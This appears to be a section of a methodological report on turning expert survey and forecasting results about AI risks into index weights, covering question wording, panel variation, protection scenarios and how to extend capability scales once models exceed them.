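Saeri and colleagues checked their results against forecasting platforms and found agreement within a factor of ten. The forecasting question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Their own threshold was a thousand times higher for deaths, at one million, and half as high for losses, at $100 billion. Agreement between answers to such different questions is weak evidence that another panel would have given the same ratings.

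The paper's confidence intervals give a better idea of how the results might change with other experts of the same kind. The estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) is 1.6 times the chance from false information (12.8%). If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the intervals imply that this ratio could range from about 1.0 to 2.6. A second panel from the same pool could reasonably have given the two risks equal weights, or given weapons and cyberattacks more than twice the weight of false information.

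In the same study, all 272 experts voted for their top three concerns, but only specialists rated severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote but 20th by mean severity, as rated by 111 specialists. The difference could be because the specialists were less worried than everyone else or because "concern" means something different from severity. Anyone with the data could find out by counting only the votes of those 111 people.

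The votes were widely spread. If people had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the leader, weapons and cyberattacks, received 26.8%. Only three risks were in the top five on both lists. For those three, a builder would get these weights:

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it | Weight from votes | Weight from chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 37% | 35% |
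| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 33% | 30% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 30% | 36% |

Dangerous capabilities falls from first to last of the three, but no weight changes by more than about six percentage points. Rankings exaggerate the instability when the estimates are close together. But overreliance's move from 20th to eighth could take it from a minor item in an index to a major one.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

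The largest effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed the odds of some other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

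The two versions differed in both the format and the examples, and either could have had a large effect, so the survey can't show which mattered more. People who think extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are the smallest percentages that come to mind. Reading about lightning first gives them much smaller numbers to choose from, and they may pick one without having any better idea of the risk.

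An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it is a guess until someone gives experts both versions.

Format also affects people who are reading a probability instead of choosing one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, and suggests giving a number in several formats. If the feedback in a Delphi study gives the group's median as "1 in 200" for one risk and "1 in 80" for another, experts may not see at once which is larger. Organisers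 could write 0.5% (5 in 1,000) and 1.25% (12.5 in 1,000) instead.

A format that discourages small numbers can distort weights as well as estimates. In the 272-expert study, each expert has 100 points to divide among the severity levels. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% for one risk and 0.01% for another. If they think in whole points and don't want to enter zero, they will give both risks one point, so the two risks get equal weight when the first should have 100 times the weight of the second. If they enter zero for the second, it gets no weight. Organisers could avoid this by offering a scale with steps such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They could also give half the panel a percentage question to see whether the ratios between risks stay the same.

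### The disputed question about AI progress

Wording also caused the dispute about the monthly panel's 23% figure for rapid AI progress. The question asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched events. The Institute first reported the figure as a probability, then corrected it to a predicted share of panellists.

A predicted share and a probability can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The expected share is

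0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

The Institute scores these answers by squared error, so 21.5% is also the expert's best answer. That figure is more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress.

Even with the report corrected, it is unclear what the answers mean, because some panellists may have misread the question in the same way. The question took up more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what panellists were being asked. At least one superforecaster later said they had given their own probability, so the average of 23% may combine answers to two different questions. The Institute dropped a separate question, on students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it.

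The researchers had a good reason for the unusual wording. Nobody can objectively score a claim that progress was "rapid", but the researchers can count the panellists who choose that description in 2030 and reward accurate predictions. One critic suggested asking each person first for their own probability and then for a prediction of the panel's answer. This would take longer, but it would keep the scoring and remove most of the confusion.

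Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress for the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected even less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. If so, two people who chose "slow" could have expected very different amounts of progress.

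### Assuming new protections or faster progress

Besides the business-as-usual ratings, Saeri and colleagues asked for a second set that assumed practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies to reduce the risks. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chances of catastrophe fell much more unevenly. These are five of the risks, with the weights that each scenario would give them:

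| Risk | Chance, business as usual | Chance with protections | Weight, business as usual | Weight with protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 22.8% | 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| AI systems with conflicting goals | about 17% | 9% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 17.6% | 13.7% |

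The probabilities fall by nearly half overall, but most of the weights barely change. The main exception is competitive dynamics, because the experts thought protections would more than halve that risk. An index of capabilities would leave this category out anyway, because no test of a model measures it. The two categories closest to capabilities, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", have almost the same weights in both scenarios.

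Environmental harm wasn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with protections the experts put its chance of catastrophe at 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. In their comments, they attributed this to the energy that large models and data centres will continue to use. Only 34 people rated this risk, fewer than any other, so its place near the top could easily change with another panel.

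Saeri and colleagues suggest several reasons why the largest risks fell most. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, protections against them may already be on the way, or large numbers may have fallen further because they started higher. The description of the protections was very short, because the researchers feared that details such as a share of GDP would influence the answers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. The same experts rated both scenarios and could see that the second was supposed to be better, which may have encouraged them to lower every rating.

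Faster AI progress affects the weights much more than these protections do. In the monthly panel's ninth survey, the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecast cybercrime losses for 2031 were only 1.5 times as high with rapid progress. If a builder gives the two harms equal weight in the slow scenario, catastrophe would get 77% of the weight in the rapid scenario and cybercrime 23%.

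The effect of rapid progress also depends on the date. It raised the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 more than twelvefold. It raised the cybercrime forecast by only about a quarter for 2026 (from $25 billion to $31 billion), but by about half for 2031. A builder who wants weights for the next few years should therefore use near-term estimates, even though the figures for 2100 get more attention.

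### When AI passes the top of the scale

Most panels that rate levels of capability describe each level with benchmark tasks, and those descriptions go out of date quickly. On 20 April 2026, the monthly panel began forecasting a measure from the testing organisation METR. It estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December had occurred within 18 days.

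Unlike a fixed benchmark, this measure can keep rising as long as METR has longer tasks to use. The hardest puzzle in the malware pilot had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours. The experts made their estimates in early 2025 and gave none for anything harder. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts at the simulated network attack, so the strongest models have very likely passed the pilot's top level.

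A builder then has to guess how the curve continues. Keeping the estimate at its last value assumes that better hacking adds no more danger. Extending the last step in a straight line would widen the gap between the two groups without any new expert judgments. Between the four-hour puzzle and the hardest one, the more worried group's average rose by about 9 percentage points for each extra hour, and the other group's by about 3.5. At those rates, for a puzzle of about eight and a half hours, the first group's estimate would reach 100% and the second group's would be about 49%, increasing the gap from 34 points to 51.

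Language models don't solve this problem. Lorenz and Fritz found that human and simulated panels agree best on questions near known baselines and diverge as questions move further from them. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study of melting ice sheets with two language models, the models' median estimates for 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Judging an AI system far beyond the top of the original scale requires a similar extrapolation from less data.

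The benchmark score also stops reflecting the weights once the leading systems all score near the top of a test. Suppose hacking has a weight of 0.4 and AI research has 0.6. If these systems all score between 97 and 99 on hacking, that test can separate their overall scores by at most 0.8 points. If their AI research scores range from 40 to 70, research can separate them by up to 18 points. Hacking then hardly affects the ranking despite its weight, even if one system is much better than the others at attacks that the old test doesn't include.

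Replacing the old test with a harder one creates a new scale, and the old weight doesn't apply to it. School examiners often compare results from different years by including some of the same questions in both years' exams. A panel could likewise rate the old top level again alongside the new one. Suppose the first panel estimated that a model at the old top level would add 33 percentage points to criminals' chance of creating malware, and a second panel estimates 25 points for that level and 40 for a harder one. The second panel's estimate for the harder level is 1.6 times its estimate for the old one, so the builder can put the harder level at about 53 points on the first panel's scale.

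This works only if experts still interpret the old level the same way. They may learn, as the biosecurity forecasters apparently did, that a model can pass an impressive test without raising the risk as much as people expected. In that case the builder should discard the first panel's numbers and use the second panel's for both levels.
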